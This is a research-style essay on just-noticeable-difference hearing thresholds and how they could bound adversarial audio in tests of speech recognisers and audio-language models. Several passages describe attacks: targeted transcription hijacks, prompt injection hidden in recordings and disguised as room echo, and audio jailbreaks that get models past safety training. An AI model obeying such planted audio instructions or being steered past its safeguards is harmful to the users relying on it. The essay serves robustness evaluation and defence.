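# Just-noticeable-difference thresholds for audio transformations and their use as limits on adversarial audio

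## Just-noticeable differences and adversarial audio

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change in a stimulus that people detect at a stated rate in a stated task. Psychologists have measured JNDs since the nineteenth century, first with lifted weights and later with light and with properties of sound such as pitch, timing and level. Adversarial audio, a much newer research subject, consists of recordings altered to make a machine, such as a speech recogniser, produce a wrong output while a person hears little or no change.

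Tests of a machine on altered recordings need a limit on the alterations, because a recording altered without limit becomes a different recording. Engineers have usually limited how much the numbers in the audio file can change. They can instead use hearing thresholds, allowing only a few specified kinds of change, such as a shift in pitch or a change in speed, and keeping each one too small for listeners to notice.

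### Thresholds and Weber's law

A listener may detect a small change on one trial and miss the same change on another, so experimenters choose a detection rate and report the change that reaches it as the threshold. The customary rate is 50%, but Moore (2023), in *Assessing mechanisms of frequency discrimination by comparison of different measures*, estimated the change at which listeners answered correctly 71% of the time. Two published thresholds for the same property can therefore differ simply because the studies used different rates.

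Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German anatomist, found in experiments with lifted weights that the JND grows in proportion to the starting value. This is Weber's law: JND = k · I, where I is the starting value and k is a constant, the Weber fraction. If a person can just tell 105 grams from 100, k is 5%, and the same person will need 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. The constant also depends on the detection rate. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* defines k as the fractional increase at which people choose correctly with probability p, so a higher p means a larger k. The law is attractive for setting limits because a single percentage would cover both loud and soft recordings, or both high and low voices.

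Hearing follows Weber's law only in part, and departs from it most sharply in timing. In *Significant variations in Weber fraction for changes in inter-onset interval*, Ungan and Yagcioglu (2014) played click trains to ten listeners and switched the gap between clicks, every 1.5 seconds, between a base value and a slightly shorter one. Listeners needed a change of about 5% on average to notice the switch at fewer than 20 clicks a second, but only about 0.5% at more than 67 a second. The threshold for a 200-millisecond gap was 5.4%, or roughly 11 milliseconds, whereas 0.5% of a 10-millisecond gap is 0.05 milliseconds. Listeners described the slow trains as a tapping rhythm and the fast ones as a pitch, so Ungan and Yagcioglu infer that two separate mechanisms are involved. The fraction for the fast trains may be smaller still, because the sound card could not shorten a gap by less than 0.0125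 milliseconds and some listeners reached that floor. A limit of 5% of any interval would be about ten times too loose for repetitions fast enough to sound like a pitch.

In *The Dynamic Range Paradox*, Simpson and Reiss (2013) point out from older measurements that Weber's law for level holds approximately for noise but not in general for pure tones (single sine waves). For tones, the Weber fraction shrinks slightly as amplitude rises, a deviation that *Uncertainty about amplitude eliminates negative masking in a pure-tone amplitude discrimination experiment* calls by its usual name, the "near-miss to Weber's law". Very quiet sounds depart from the law much further. According to *Coding accuracy on the psychophysical scale*, the Weber fraction for sound intensity is highest at the threshold of hearing, then drops quickly to a plateau as intensity rises.

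The smallest frequency change a listener can detect depends on the tone's frequency. *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* (Oxenham, 2023) reports that trained listeners detect changes of less than 1% but do worse above about 4 kHz. Moore found that the percentage change listeners needed to detect slow fluctuations in a tone's frequency rose between 2 and 6 kHz and stayed roughly constant from 6 to 10 kHz. *Does Sound Timing Organization Matter?* gives a typical threshold of 1 to 3 Hz for tones up to 1,000 Hz. Two hertz is 1% of a 200 Hz tone and 0.2% of a 1,000 Hz tone, so a single percentage would not describe the threshold well at both frequencies.

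### Sound as a list of numbers

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), and each sample is usually a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Engineers compare the amplitudes of two signals in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold ratio is 20 dB and a doubling is about 6 dB.

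The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) shows more of what a listener hears than the list of samples does. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and expresses each frame as a sum of sine waves. For each frame and frequency, it gives the sine wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). Software can alter a recording in this form and then turn it back into samples. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on language models that take speech or other sound as direct input (audio-language models), includes changes of speed and pitch made in this way. To slow a recording down without lowering the pitch of the voice, the software adjusts how far the phase advances from one frame to the next.

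Voiced speech, such as a vowel, is a repeating wave. Listeners hear its repetition rate, called the fundamental frequency or F0, as pitch. Oxenham gives an average F0 of about 100 Hz for men's voices and 200 Hz for women's. The wave also contains harmonics, sine waves at two, three, four times F0 and so on, and people hear the pitch of F0 even when the component at F0 is missing. The smooth outline of the energy across these frequencies is the spectral envelope. It carries vowel quality and timbre, which is why a singer can hold the same "ah" on two different notes.

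Because pitch intervals correspond to frequency ratios, differences in F0 are easier to state in cents than in hertz. A cent is one hundredth of a semitone, and an octave is 1,200 cents. The distance between two frequencies is 1,200 · log₂(f₂/f₁) cents. A voice that rises from 200 Hz to 202 Hz has moved 1%, or about 17 cents. A full semitone would take it to about 212 Hz.

A filter is an operation that treats some frequencies differently from others, and its group delay at a given frequency is how long it delays the energy near that frequency. This equals the negative slope of the filter's phase against frequency, τ(ω) = −dφ/dω. A delay that is the same at every frequency only makes the recording start later. But if low frequencies lag behind high ones by, say, 20 milliseconds, a sharp click becomes a brief chirp, even though its energy at each frequency is unchanged.

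### Two ways to bound an adversarial example

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example for images, which also applies to sound. Given an input x and a classifier C, an adversarial example is an input x′ that a person would find similar to x but for which C(x′) ≠ C(x). Checking that the classifier's outputs differ takes one run of the classifier, but checking similarity would require a formal account of human perception. Nobody has one, so researchers use a formula instead.

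For speech recognisers, the first condition must also be stricter. Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains nothing if the recogniser merely misspells "test sentence". They therefore study targeted examples, in which the attacker chooses a phrase in advance and succeeds only if the transcript matches it letter for letter.

The usual formula for similarity limits the size of an additive perturbation. The attacker adds a signal δ to the recording x, sample by sample, to produce x′ = x + δ. The most common limit is that no sample may change by more than a fixed amount ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Limits based on other ℓp norms restrict an overall sum of the changes.

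The alternative is a transformation set, which contains every version of the recording that a few named operations can produce with each parameter kept within its own stated range. Each version is x′ = T(x; θ), where θ is a short list of parameters, such as a pitch shift in cents, a speed factor and a level change in decibels. Engstrom and colleagues used three parameters for images, one for rotation and two for horizontal and vertical shifts.

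These bounds allow very different amounts of freedom. One second of audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, and an additive attacker may set every one of them independently. If each sample can move by up to 100 steps in either direction, the number of possible perturbations for that one second has more than 36,000 digits. A transformation set may have five to ten parameters in all. With twenty settings for each, five parameters give 3.2 million versions of the recording and ten give about ten trillion. That is a lot of audio, but next to the additive case it is almost nothing. (The count climbs again if the parameters may vary over time. Ten parameters with a fresh value fifty times a second are already 500 free numbers per second.)

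Changing only a few parameters can still greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and movement on each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the most damaging one. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 31%. However, they allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and movements of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, and a person would immediately notice a 30-degree tilt. They chose these limits to keep the pictures looking natural, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if the limits came from visual thresholds.

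A model that is robust to every small additive perturbation δ is not necessarily robust to small transformations, because a transformation that is hard to hear can require a large δ. For example, nobody who hears a steady 500 Hz tone alone will notice if it starts one millisecond late. But a millisecond is half a cycle of that tone, so each peak now falls where a trough used to be, and the δ between the two recordings is twice as large as the original recording. Any useful additive limit would exclude it. Small rotations of an image also cause large pixel changes, which is the reason Engstrom and colleagues give for looking beyond ℓp norms. They found robustness to pixel noise and robustness to rotation "largely orthogonal". Training a model against pixel noise did not protect it from rotation, and the two attacks together did more harm than either alone. *Adversarial Training and Robustness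 for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves, for one simplified classification task, that a model must give up some of one kind of robustness to gain the other. Both results concern images or an abstract task, so they strongly suggest that the same holds for audio but do not establish it.

### Limits in the first attacks on speech recognisers

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's published version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text, by adding a signal to recordings. They assumed an attacker who has full knowledge of the network and feeds it the file directly, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong phrases at random for each, and made the network transcribe the recording as the chosen phrase every time.

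Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation δ in decibels, comparing its highest peak with that of the recording. The mean was −31 dB, which makes the peak of the added signal about one thirty-fifth of the peak of the speech. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the added signal peaks at more than a sixth of the speech. They concede that decibels "may not be a perfect measure of distortion", but argue that a small enough perturbation will be inaudible whatever the measure. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how small the perturbation must be.

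Later work still capped the change to each sample, but the cap varied. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, reports a maximum change of 100 in Carlini and Wagner's attack and 400 in two later ones, and describes 500 as "fairly perceptible". None of these figures came from a threshold measurement. No single figure could mark the limit of audibility, because a change of 400 that is inaudible under loud speech may be easy to hear in a pause.

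Limits on the speech-to-noise ratio have the same problem. *TransferBreaker* (2026) kept the energy of its perturbations to about one five-hundredth of the speech energy (27 dB) and scored about four hours of the altered Polish speech with standard quality measures. Intelligibility was nearly perfect, at 0.97 out of 1, but predicted sound quality was only fair to good, at 3.0 on a scale with a maximum of 4.5, mainly because a faint hiss remained in the silences between words.

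In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) made 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips and had 200 volunteers rate how similar the clips in a pair sounded. Signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of just 0.18 with the ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). The study covered only music, and it measured similarity, whereas a threshold study would ask whether people hear any difference at all. Part of the mismatch must also come from the mix of alterations, which included changes of pitch and speed as well as added noise. Sample-by-sample measures handle pitch and speed changes badly, as the delayed tone illustrates. Still, 0.18 is very low for a measure that so many attacks have used as a proxy for hearing. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) likewise reports that ℓp distances correlate poorly with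 what people hear, and gives this as the reason for basing limits on masking, the tendency of one sound to hide another.

Defining an audio alteration by parameters does not make it imperceptible unless the parameter ranges are based on just-noticeable differences. Liu and colleagues describe their alterations as imperceptible, yet they allow pitch shifts of up to five semitones (500 cents), when trained listeners can detect shifts of less than 17 cents.

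A transformation set with measured thresholds for its ranges would tie the limit directly to what listeners can hear, and it would be small enough to search far more thoroughly than a set of additive perturbations. But attackers need not stay within it. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks that get such models past their safety training, divides waveform manipulations into perturbations optimised against a particular model and standard audio processing without optimisation. Optimised perturbations will nearly always fall outside a set of five or ten parameters. Standard processing is the kind of change the set could include, but attacks may apply it at strengths that anyone could hear. Whether a small set of transformations, each held to its hearing threshold, contains the attacks that matter for the safety of speech recognisers and audio-language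 models is therefore an open question.

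## When it matters whether a person can hear the change

A hearing threshold is a sensible limit on an attack only if someone who could stop the attack is listening. Anyone setting such a limit therefore has to decide first who that listener is. It could be someone playing a recording to a voice assistant, a colleague in the same room, or an investigator with headphones. There may also be no such listener, because the user is the attacker.

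How much an attacker can change the audio depends on whether it matters that a person can hear the change. In some attacks, the change must stay below the just-noticeable difference (JND). In others, it can be audible if it could pass for ordinary sound, like an echo or a poor phone line. Some attacks allow obvious changes as long as people can still make out the words, and others give no reason to limit the change.

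### Listening with and without the original

In a typical JND experiment, listeners hear the original and the altered sound in succession and know that the two may differ. Most people whom an attacker wants to fool hear only the altered version and have to judge it against their idea of what such a recording should sound like, and recordings vary widely. Trained listeners can tell a voice at 202 Hz from the same voice at 200 Hz when they hear one after the other, but someone who has never heard the speaker has no way of knowing which pitch is right.

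Listeners can notice added noise such as a hiss without hearing the original, but having the original for comparison helps. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a test on 100 clips of read English speech, each with a perturbation designed to be masked by the voice. Eighty people recruited online each answered one of three questions. Those who heard a single clip reported noise in 23% of the altered clips and 19% of the untouched ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who heard both versions and had to pick the more natural one chose the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those asked whether two clips were identical said yes for 76% of the pairs containing an altered clip and 85% of the pairs that really were identical.

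Guessing affects these three figures differently, so they need correcting before they are compared. A crude correction is to assume that listeners who miss the change answer as they would if there were none, and guess at random when they must choose. On that assumption, they heard the change in about 5% of the single clips, 11% of the same-or-different pairs and 32% of the pairs where they had to pick the original. They thus heard the same perturbation about six times as often when picking the original from a pair as when judging a single clip. They could also replay the clips and got slightly better with practice, and somebody who hears a sound once is unlikely to have either advantage.

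Having the original for comparison matters much less when the perturbation is more obvious. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, put similar questions to 25 colleagues and friends. Listeners judged 36% of single clips from the best-hidden attack to be clean, against 82% of the originals, and picked out the original in 80% of pairs. The same correction gives nearly equal detection rates of 56% for single clips and 60% for pairs. Each listener heard only two such clips per question, so the figures are rough. The advantage of having the original seems to be largest for barely audible changes, and a JND limit permits only changes of that size or smaller. The advantage should be larger still for small shifts in pitch or timing, which leave no hiss, although neither study tested them.

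### Four listeners

The first listener is a victim who plays an altered recording near a device or gives it to an assistant. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied a version of this case in which an attacker plants an instruction in a recording, such as one of a meeting, and the user later asks an audio-language model to transcribe it. The attacker controls the recording but not the user's request, and the user is present during the attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that the altered recording must be "perceptually indistinguishable" from a harmless one.

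A JND limit is stricter than this situation requires, because the user rarely has a clean copy and is listening to what people say in the meeting, not to the acoustics. The attack exploits this by making its changes resemble reverberation, the echo of a room. Chen and colleagues compared the altered speech with a copy of the original that had reverberation added, and measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 dB. A listener who had the original would probably notice the added echo, but one who didn't would hear a meeting in an echoing room. Plausibility is therefore a better limit for most victims. A JND limit makes sense for a recording that the victim knows well, such as a favourite song, or for a designer who wants to cover the most attentive victim. Some software agents fetch audio from web pages and messages by themselves, so there may be no listener at all.

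A bystander who hears sound played in a room also has no original to compare it with, and is usually only half listening. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) comes close to testing this case. It used six clips that a speech recogniser always transcribed as the attacker's phrase, and played each one three times to 25 people. They were asked first whether anything sounded abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally which of eight phrases the clip contained. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, while about three would have done so by guessing at random. The paper concludes that the clips "sound like mere noise".

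A person can notice a sound without making out the command in it. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used an earlier study's method to make garbled commands of a kind that none of that study's listeners had managed to transcribe. Listeners who heard each command forwards and backwards could tell which version contained English. In further experiments, listeners completed well-known phrases and solved simple sums from speech garbled in the same way. They knew there was speech to find, though, which a bystander would not. The appropriate limit here is whether the sound would seem ordinary in the room where it is played. A JND measurement cannot determine this, because the same burst of static may seem ordinary beside an old radio but alarm people in a library.

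The person who checks recordings afterwards is the most attentive of the four. A fraud investigator can replay a call, put on headphones and listen for signs of tampering. If the investigator also has the original file, hearing hardly matters, because software can subtract one file from the other and expose any change, however faint. A side-by-side JND is more appropriate when the investigator has a separate recording of the same event, such as one made on another phone, because the two files would differ even without tampering.

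More often, the person checking has one file and nothing to compare it with. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that attacks should then be plausible, a weaker requirement than being imperceptible. A "surreptitious" attack has to satisfy the constraints of the processing pipeline around the model and also sound plausible to trained people. Meeting both demands produced more distortion than earlier attacks had, so paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, listened to the clips and judged their plausibility in sessions that averaged 25 minutes.

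Online listening tests are a doubtful way to establish that a sound is imperceptible, because nobody controls the participants' hearing or equipment and researchers define "imperceptible" only loosely. The 2021 study accepts this but argues that equipment and hearing sensitivity are irrelevant to plausibility. That argument is reasonable for casual listeners, who will also hear the attack on cheap speakers, but less convincing for professional reviewers, since an artefact that is inaudible on a laptop speaker may be obvious on good headphones.

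Sometimes people have to keep a recording even if they notice the change, so an attacker may only need to leave it usable. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives the example of recordings in legal contexts, where defenders who notice the noise cannot simply make a new recording. The paper describes an attack that aims to preserve normal use, and does not claim that the noise is truly imperceptible. The attack's average quality rating was 3.01, barely above the 3 that the paper treats as acceptable.

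Intelligibility is a very loose limit on adversarial audio. In the listening test for *SirenAttack* (2019), 200 native English speakers recognised 92.0% of altered clips correctly and 93.5% of unaltered ones, but 38.5% of the listeners found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. Ettenhofer and colleagues also had listeners transcribe clips, and every transcription was correct, even for an attack whose clips passed as clean only 6% of the time.

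A user who attacks the model directly has the original audio and can compare it with the altered version as closely as he likes, but he doesn't care how the result sounds. This is the usual position in a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model past its safety training. Chen and colleagues say that such an attacker has "minimal need for perceptual stealth". Limits based on human hearing therefore don't apply. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* notes that even ordinary audio edits can shift a model's input in ways that matter for safety. The only remaining constraint is that the model must still understand the request well enough to give a useful answer.

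### Do real attackers need to be inaudible?

The direct user illustrates a complaint that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made about the whole field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. More than fifty papers on defences, mostly for images, had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Many justified the work as security research. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such a restriction.

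Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted must take the input they are given and change it so little that no person could detect the change. Others can change it noticeably as long as its content survives. Some can submit anything that looks genuine, or anything that carries their payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email. The least restricted can submit whatever they want. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work under the strictest of these limits, and found no compelling example. A less noticeable change often helps an attacker, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a cruder change or start from different material.

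Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers willingly accept the altered picture. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than making the subtle stickers that researchers had worried would cause a self-driving car to misread it, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Their audio example is a voicemail or television advertisement that makes a home assistant unlock a door. The recording only has to sound innocent, and even that matters only if somebody is in the room and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation would hardly worry about how the command sounds.

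The attack on audio-language models by Chen and colleagues, eight years later, is a better candidate for the missing example, because the victim is present and might notice. Even there, the audio only has to pass as a recording with some echo. The 2018 argument therefore holds up well for audio, and it is a reason not to present a JND limit as a description of what attackers do.

A good reply is that small changes make a model easier to test, whether or not anyone is attacking it. To test a model on altered inputs, the tester needs to know the right answer for each one, and nobody can label millions of variants by hand. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, recount that an early paper by Goodfellow and two others used small perturbations to avoid this labelling. If a change is too small to affect the right answer, the original label still applies, so the tester can count any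 new wrong answer as an error.

Changes to audio below the JND can reveal a model's mistakes. If people cannot tell two recordings apart, the correct transcript is the same for both, and so is the correct decision about whether to refuse a spoken request. A model that refuses one and complies with the other has made a mistake, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. A model that measures a note's frequency to the nearest hertz would be an exception, since its correct output can differ between recordings that sound the same.

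This reply justifies allowing only small changes, but does not by itself justify setting the limit at the JND. Raising a voice by a semitone is easy to hear but leaves every word intact, so a test of transcription could allow changes well above the JND. The same shift would change the correct answer if the task were to name the note a singer is holding, so that test needs a tighter limit. A limit at the JND is safe for nearly every task, so the tester does not have to work out for each one how large a change would alter the answer.

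Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Goodfellow and his colleagues had hoped that solutions for small perturbations would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues report that they apparently did not. They tested the best defence then available against small changes to images of handwritten digits by altering only the background of each image, without limiting the size of the change. The digits stayed legible, but the defence failed completely. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. It took a median of six tries to find one and required no access to the model's internals. A speech model could likewise handle every change below the JND and still fail when someone plays the same request at one and a half times the speed. Testing it against a direct user requires a second set of transformations, with limits that don't depend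 on what people can hear.

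## Measuring a threshold in a listening test

To find a just-noticeable difference (JND), an experimenter asks a listener the same question many times while varying the size of the change, and calculates the threshold from the answers. The result depends on the sounds, the question and the calculation as well as the listener's hearing, which is why estimates of the threshold for speech tempo range from 5% to 15%. It is worth checking how a published threshold was measured before using it as a limit on adversarial audio.

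### Choosing the sounds

The sounds in a comparison should differ only in the property under test, because listeners will use any other difference they can find. If raising the pitch of a vowel also makes it slightly louder, the experimenter may be measuring a loudness threshold without knowing it. Synthetic sounds make such differences easy to control. *Tone Language Speakers and Musicians Share Enhanced Perceptual and Cognitive Abilities* (Bidelman, Hutka and Moreno, 2013) measured thresholds for fundamental frequency (F0) with 200-millisecond tones containing ten harmonics of a 220 Hz fundamental. Each tone faded in and out over 10 milliseconds, since an abrupt start or end produces a click.

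Natural speech takes more work to prepare. In *The role of segment rate in speech tempo perception by English listeners*, Plug and Smith (2021) tested whether phrases with more consonants per syllable sound faster. One speaker recorded every phrase twice, and they kept the version closer to her average in duration and pitch. They then used software to give all the test phrases the same length (1.25 seconds), average level and pitch contour. They matched the pitch because earlier studies had found that higher or more varied pitch makes speech sound faster.

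Software that changes pitch or speed can leave audible traces, such as a slight roughness. A listener who hears the roughness can pick out the altered recording without noticing any change in speed. A psychologist studying tempo perception should prevent this by passing the original through the same software. Somebody setting a limit on an attacker's transformations should leave the original untouched, because the attacker's version will contain the roughness, and a threshold that ignores it would allow changes that listeners can hear.

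### Choosing the question

In a same–different test, the listener hears two sounds and says whether they differ. Some people say "different" more readily than others, so the experimenter has to include pairs of identical sounds and count how often listeners call them different. Boston Audio Society's *Wishful Thinking* describes a 1986 report by Martin Colloms, who concluded that amplifiers sound different because listeners in a blind test had been right 63% of the time. He had analysed only the trials in which the amplifiers differed, leaving out about a quarter of the experiment. A listener who hears no difference but says "different" on 63% of all trials would get the same score.

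Forced-choice tests largely avoid this problem. In the two-interval version, the listener hears the original and the altered sound in random order and has to say which was, for example, higher in pitch. The listener can't answer "no difference", so it doesn't matter how readily they report a difference. Guessing gives 50% correct. A three-interval test has two identical sounds and one altered one, and guessing gives 33%. It also works for changes that listeners can't describe, because they only need to pick the odd one out.

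In an ABX test, the listener hears A, B and then X, and says which of the two X is. Hi-fi enthusiasts have long used this test to settle arguments over equipment. The listener doesn't need a description of the difference here either, and guessing also gives 50% correct answers. But the listener has to compare X with two other sounds, which makes the task harder than a two-interval choice.

### The psychometric function and d′

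The psychometric function is the curve that relates the size of a change to the share of trials on which listeners detect it. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, points out that in a forced-choice test the curve starts at the guessing rate, because listeners have to answer even when there is no change. It then rises smoothly towards 100%, with no jump at the threshold, which is the size of change at which the curve crosses the chosen detection rate.

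A percentage correct is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the task and sometimes on the listener's preference for one answer. Researchers therefore convert it to d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a sound makes a slightly different impression each time someone hears it. The impressions made by the original sound form a bell curve, and those made by the altered sound form a second curve of the same width, shifted slightly from the first. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the sounds apart.

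Suppose a listener hears one sound at a time and says whether it is altered. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of altered sounds that the listener calls altered, F is the share of originals that the listener calls altered, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A suspicious listener might have H = 84% and F = 50%, and a cautious one H = 50% and F = 16%. Their values of H are very different, but d′ is about 1 for both, so they hear the change equally well.

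In a two-interval test, the listener compares two impressions and chooses the stronger. The difference between the impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The listener is right whenever this difference is positive, so:

share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d′ = 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%.

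The same listener, with d′ = 1, would score about 63% in a three-interval test. The score is even lower in an ABX test if the listener hears each sound once and doesn't know beforehand whether A or B is the original. The listener correctly identifies which of the two is the original 76% of the time, and correctly classifies X on its own 69% of the time. The final answer is right if both judgements are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.76 × 0.69 + 0.24 × 0.31, or about 60%, of the time.

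Thresholds from different tasks are not directly comparable, even at the same percentage correct. A score of 70.7% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77 in a two-interval test and about 1.27 in a three-interval test. If d′ grows in proportion to the size of the change, as Levitt assumes for his forced-choice curves, the three-interval threshold will be about 1.6 times as large for the same listener.

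### Fixed levels or a staircase

The method of constant stimuli measures the whole curve. The experimenter chooses several sizes of change in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and fits a curve to the share of correct answers at each size. Levitt's rule of thumb is that the sizes should cover roughly the range from 10% to 90% detection, which often takes a preliminary experiment to find. The method's main drawback is that it wastes trials. MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a laboratory class explain that trials on which the change is obvious or far too faint to hear do little to improve the threshold estimate.

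A staircase avoids most of those trials by making the next change smaller when the listener does well and larger after a mistake. The simplest rule steps down after each right answer and up after each wrong one, so it settles at the change size where right and wrong answers are equally likely. This doesn't work in a two-interval test, because guessing already gives 50% correct.

The usual remedy is the two-down, one-up rule, under which the change shrinks only after two right answers in a row and grows after any wrong answer. If the listener is right with probability p at the current size, two right answers in a row have probability p². At p = 0.9, the next move is downwards 81% of the time, and at p = 0.6 only 36% of the time. The staircase therefore moves towards the size at which upward and downward moves are equally likely, where p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707. Requiring three right answers in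 a row would give p³ = 0.5 and p = 0.794.

Bidelman and colleagues used the two-down, one-up rule for their F0 test. On each trial, listeners heard two 220 Hz tones and one higher tone in random order, with 400-millisecond gaps, and picked the highest. The difference started at 20%, just over three semitones. Each step halved or doubled it until the staircase had changed direction four times. After that, each step changed it by a factor of √2 (about 1.41). A run might begin as follows (the answers are invented).

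| Trials | Difference in F0 | Answers | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20% | right, right | halve |
| 3–4 | 10% | right, right | halve |
| 5–6 | 5% | right, right | halve |
| 7–8 | 2.5% | right, wrong | double (first reversal) |
| 9–10 | 5% | right, right | halve (second reversal) |
| 11 | 2.5% | wrong | double (third reversal) |
| 12–13 | 5% | right, right | halve (fourth reversal) |
| 14–15 | 2.5% | right, right | divide by 1.41 |
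| 16 | 1.8% | wrong | multiply by 1.41 (fifth reversal) |
| 17–18 | 2.5% | right, right | divide by 1.41 (sixth reversal) |

A run ended after fourteen reversals. Bidelman and colleagues discarded the first six, which depend heavily on the starting point, and took the geometric mean of the last eight. If the invented listener kept reversing at 1.8% and 2.5%, the threshold for the run would be about 2.1%. Each real listener completed three runs, and that person's threshold was the average of the three.

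Staircases almost always start with a change that is easy to hear. In the mailing-list discussion *Estimation of auditory sensory thresholds from below*, Ellermeier quotes a researcher who suggests that listeners starting below the threshold may not listen in the best way, because they haven't learned from easy trials what to listen for.

Besides saving time, a staircase follows a listener whose performance drifts during the session, as Levitt notes, while the method of constant stimuli mixes fresh and tired trials. The staircase also requires only that larger changes be easier to detect, not that the curve have a particular shape. However, listeners may recognise the rule and anticipate the next trial. That matters less in a forced-choice test, since knowing that the next trial will be harder doesn't reveal which interval contains the change.

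The more serious drawback for setting a limit on adversarial audio is that a staircase finds only one point on the curve. A change at the 70.7% point is quite audible. If d′ is proportional to the size of the change, a two-interval listener who scores 70.7% at the threshold will still score about 61% at half the threshold, compared with 50% from guessing. A designer who wants a change that people almost never detect needs to know the bottom of the curve, where a staircase places few trials. A sensible approach is to find the region with a staircase and then run many trials at the proposed limit.

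### Speech tempo: 15%, 10% or 5%

Hugo Quené, a phonetician at Utrecht University, obtained several thresholds for speech tempo using different methods. In *What is the Just Noticeable Difference for tempo in speech* (2004), he first had listeners detect a gradual drift in tempo and found a threshold of 15%, which he argued was too high. A same–different comparison of pairs gave a threshold of about 10%.

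A workshop abstract, *On the Just Noticeable Difference for tempo in speech*, attributes the high figure for drift to natural pauses in the recordings. It also reports a two-interval forced-choice experiment without drift, in which the threshold was about 5%. Quené (2007), *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech*, then used recordings of several speakers in two experiments, one same–different and one two-interval forced-choice, and again found a threshold of about 5%. A control experiment suggested that listeners were not relying on traces left by the software that changed the tempo.

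The choice of task explains only part of the difference between the three figures. The later work also included a same–different experiment, so the task alone cannot explain why the estimate fell from 10% to 5%. The choice of recordings and the point on the psychometric function that counted as the threshold may have mattered too. The 5% figure is the best supported of the three because it rests on more than one experiment, several voices and a check on the software.

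The threshold for drift also depends on how long the listener has to notice it. *Detection of linear temporal drift in sound sequences* (2003) describes experiments with sequences of two to nine brief sounds whose spacing steadily grew or shrank. It reports that the threshold fell as the number of intervals increased and rose when the intervals were longer. A single drift threshold would therefore not suit both a two-word command and a minute of conversation.

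Pauses complicate studies of tempo perception, but real recordings contain them too, so a listener who hears only an altered recording might miss a drift considerably larger than 5%. A 15% limit would still permit passages at three times the threshold for anyone who compares them directly with the original. If the limit is supposed to guarantee that people cannot hear the change, 5% is safer, even for speeds that vary over time.

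The threshold still applies only to a change in the tempo of the speech as a whole. Plug and Smith took 5% as the smallest noticeable difference in tempo and played 50 listeners 256 pairs of phrases matched in duration and number of syllables. Where the phrases in a pair differed in the number of vowels and consonants per second, they differed by 6% to 31%. Listeners rated the second phrase on a seven-point scale from much slower to much faster, and did not appear to hear phrases with more consonants as faster. Plug and Smith had anticipated that a difference might have to be well above the JND to affect a judgement. A limit based on the wrong measure of speed could therefore be much tighter or looser than it seems.

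Quené examined 15-minute interviews with 80 Dutch speakers and found that average tempo typically differed between speakers by more than the 5% threshold. Tempo also varied by more than 5% within a single speaker's interview. A victim without the original recording is therefore unlikely to recognise a 5% change as tampering.

### When listeners fail to hear a difference

Developers of an attack often want to show that people can't hear it, but a listening test may produce no significant result only because it was too short. Leventhal (1986) argued that short tests are biased against people who believe that a difference is audible.

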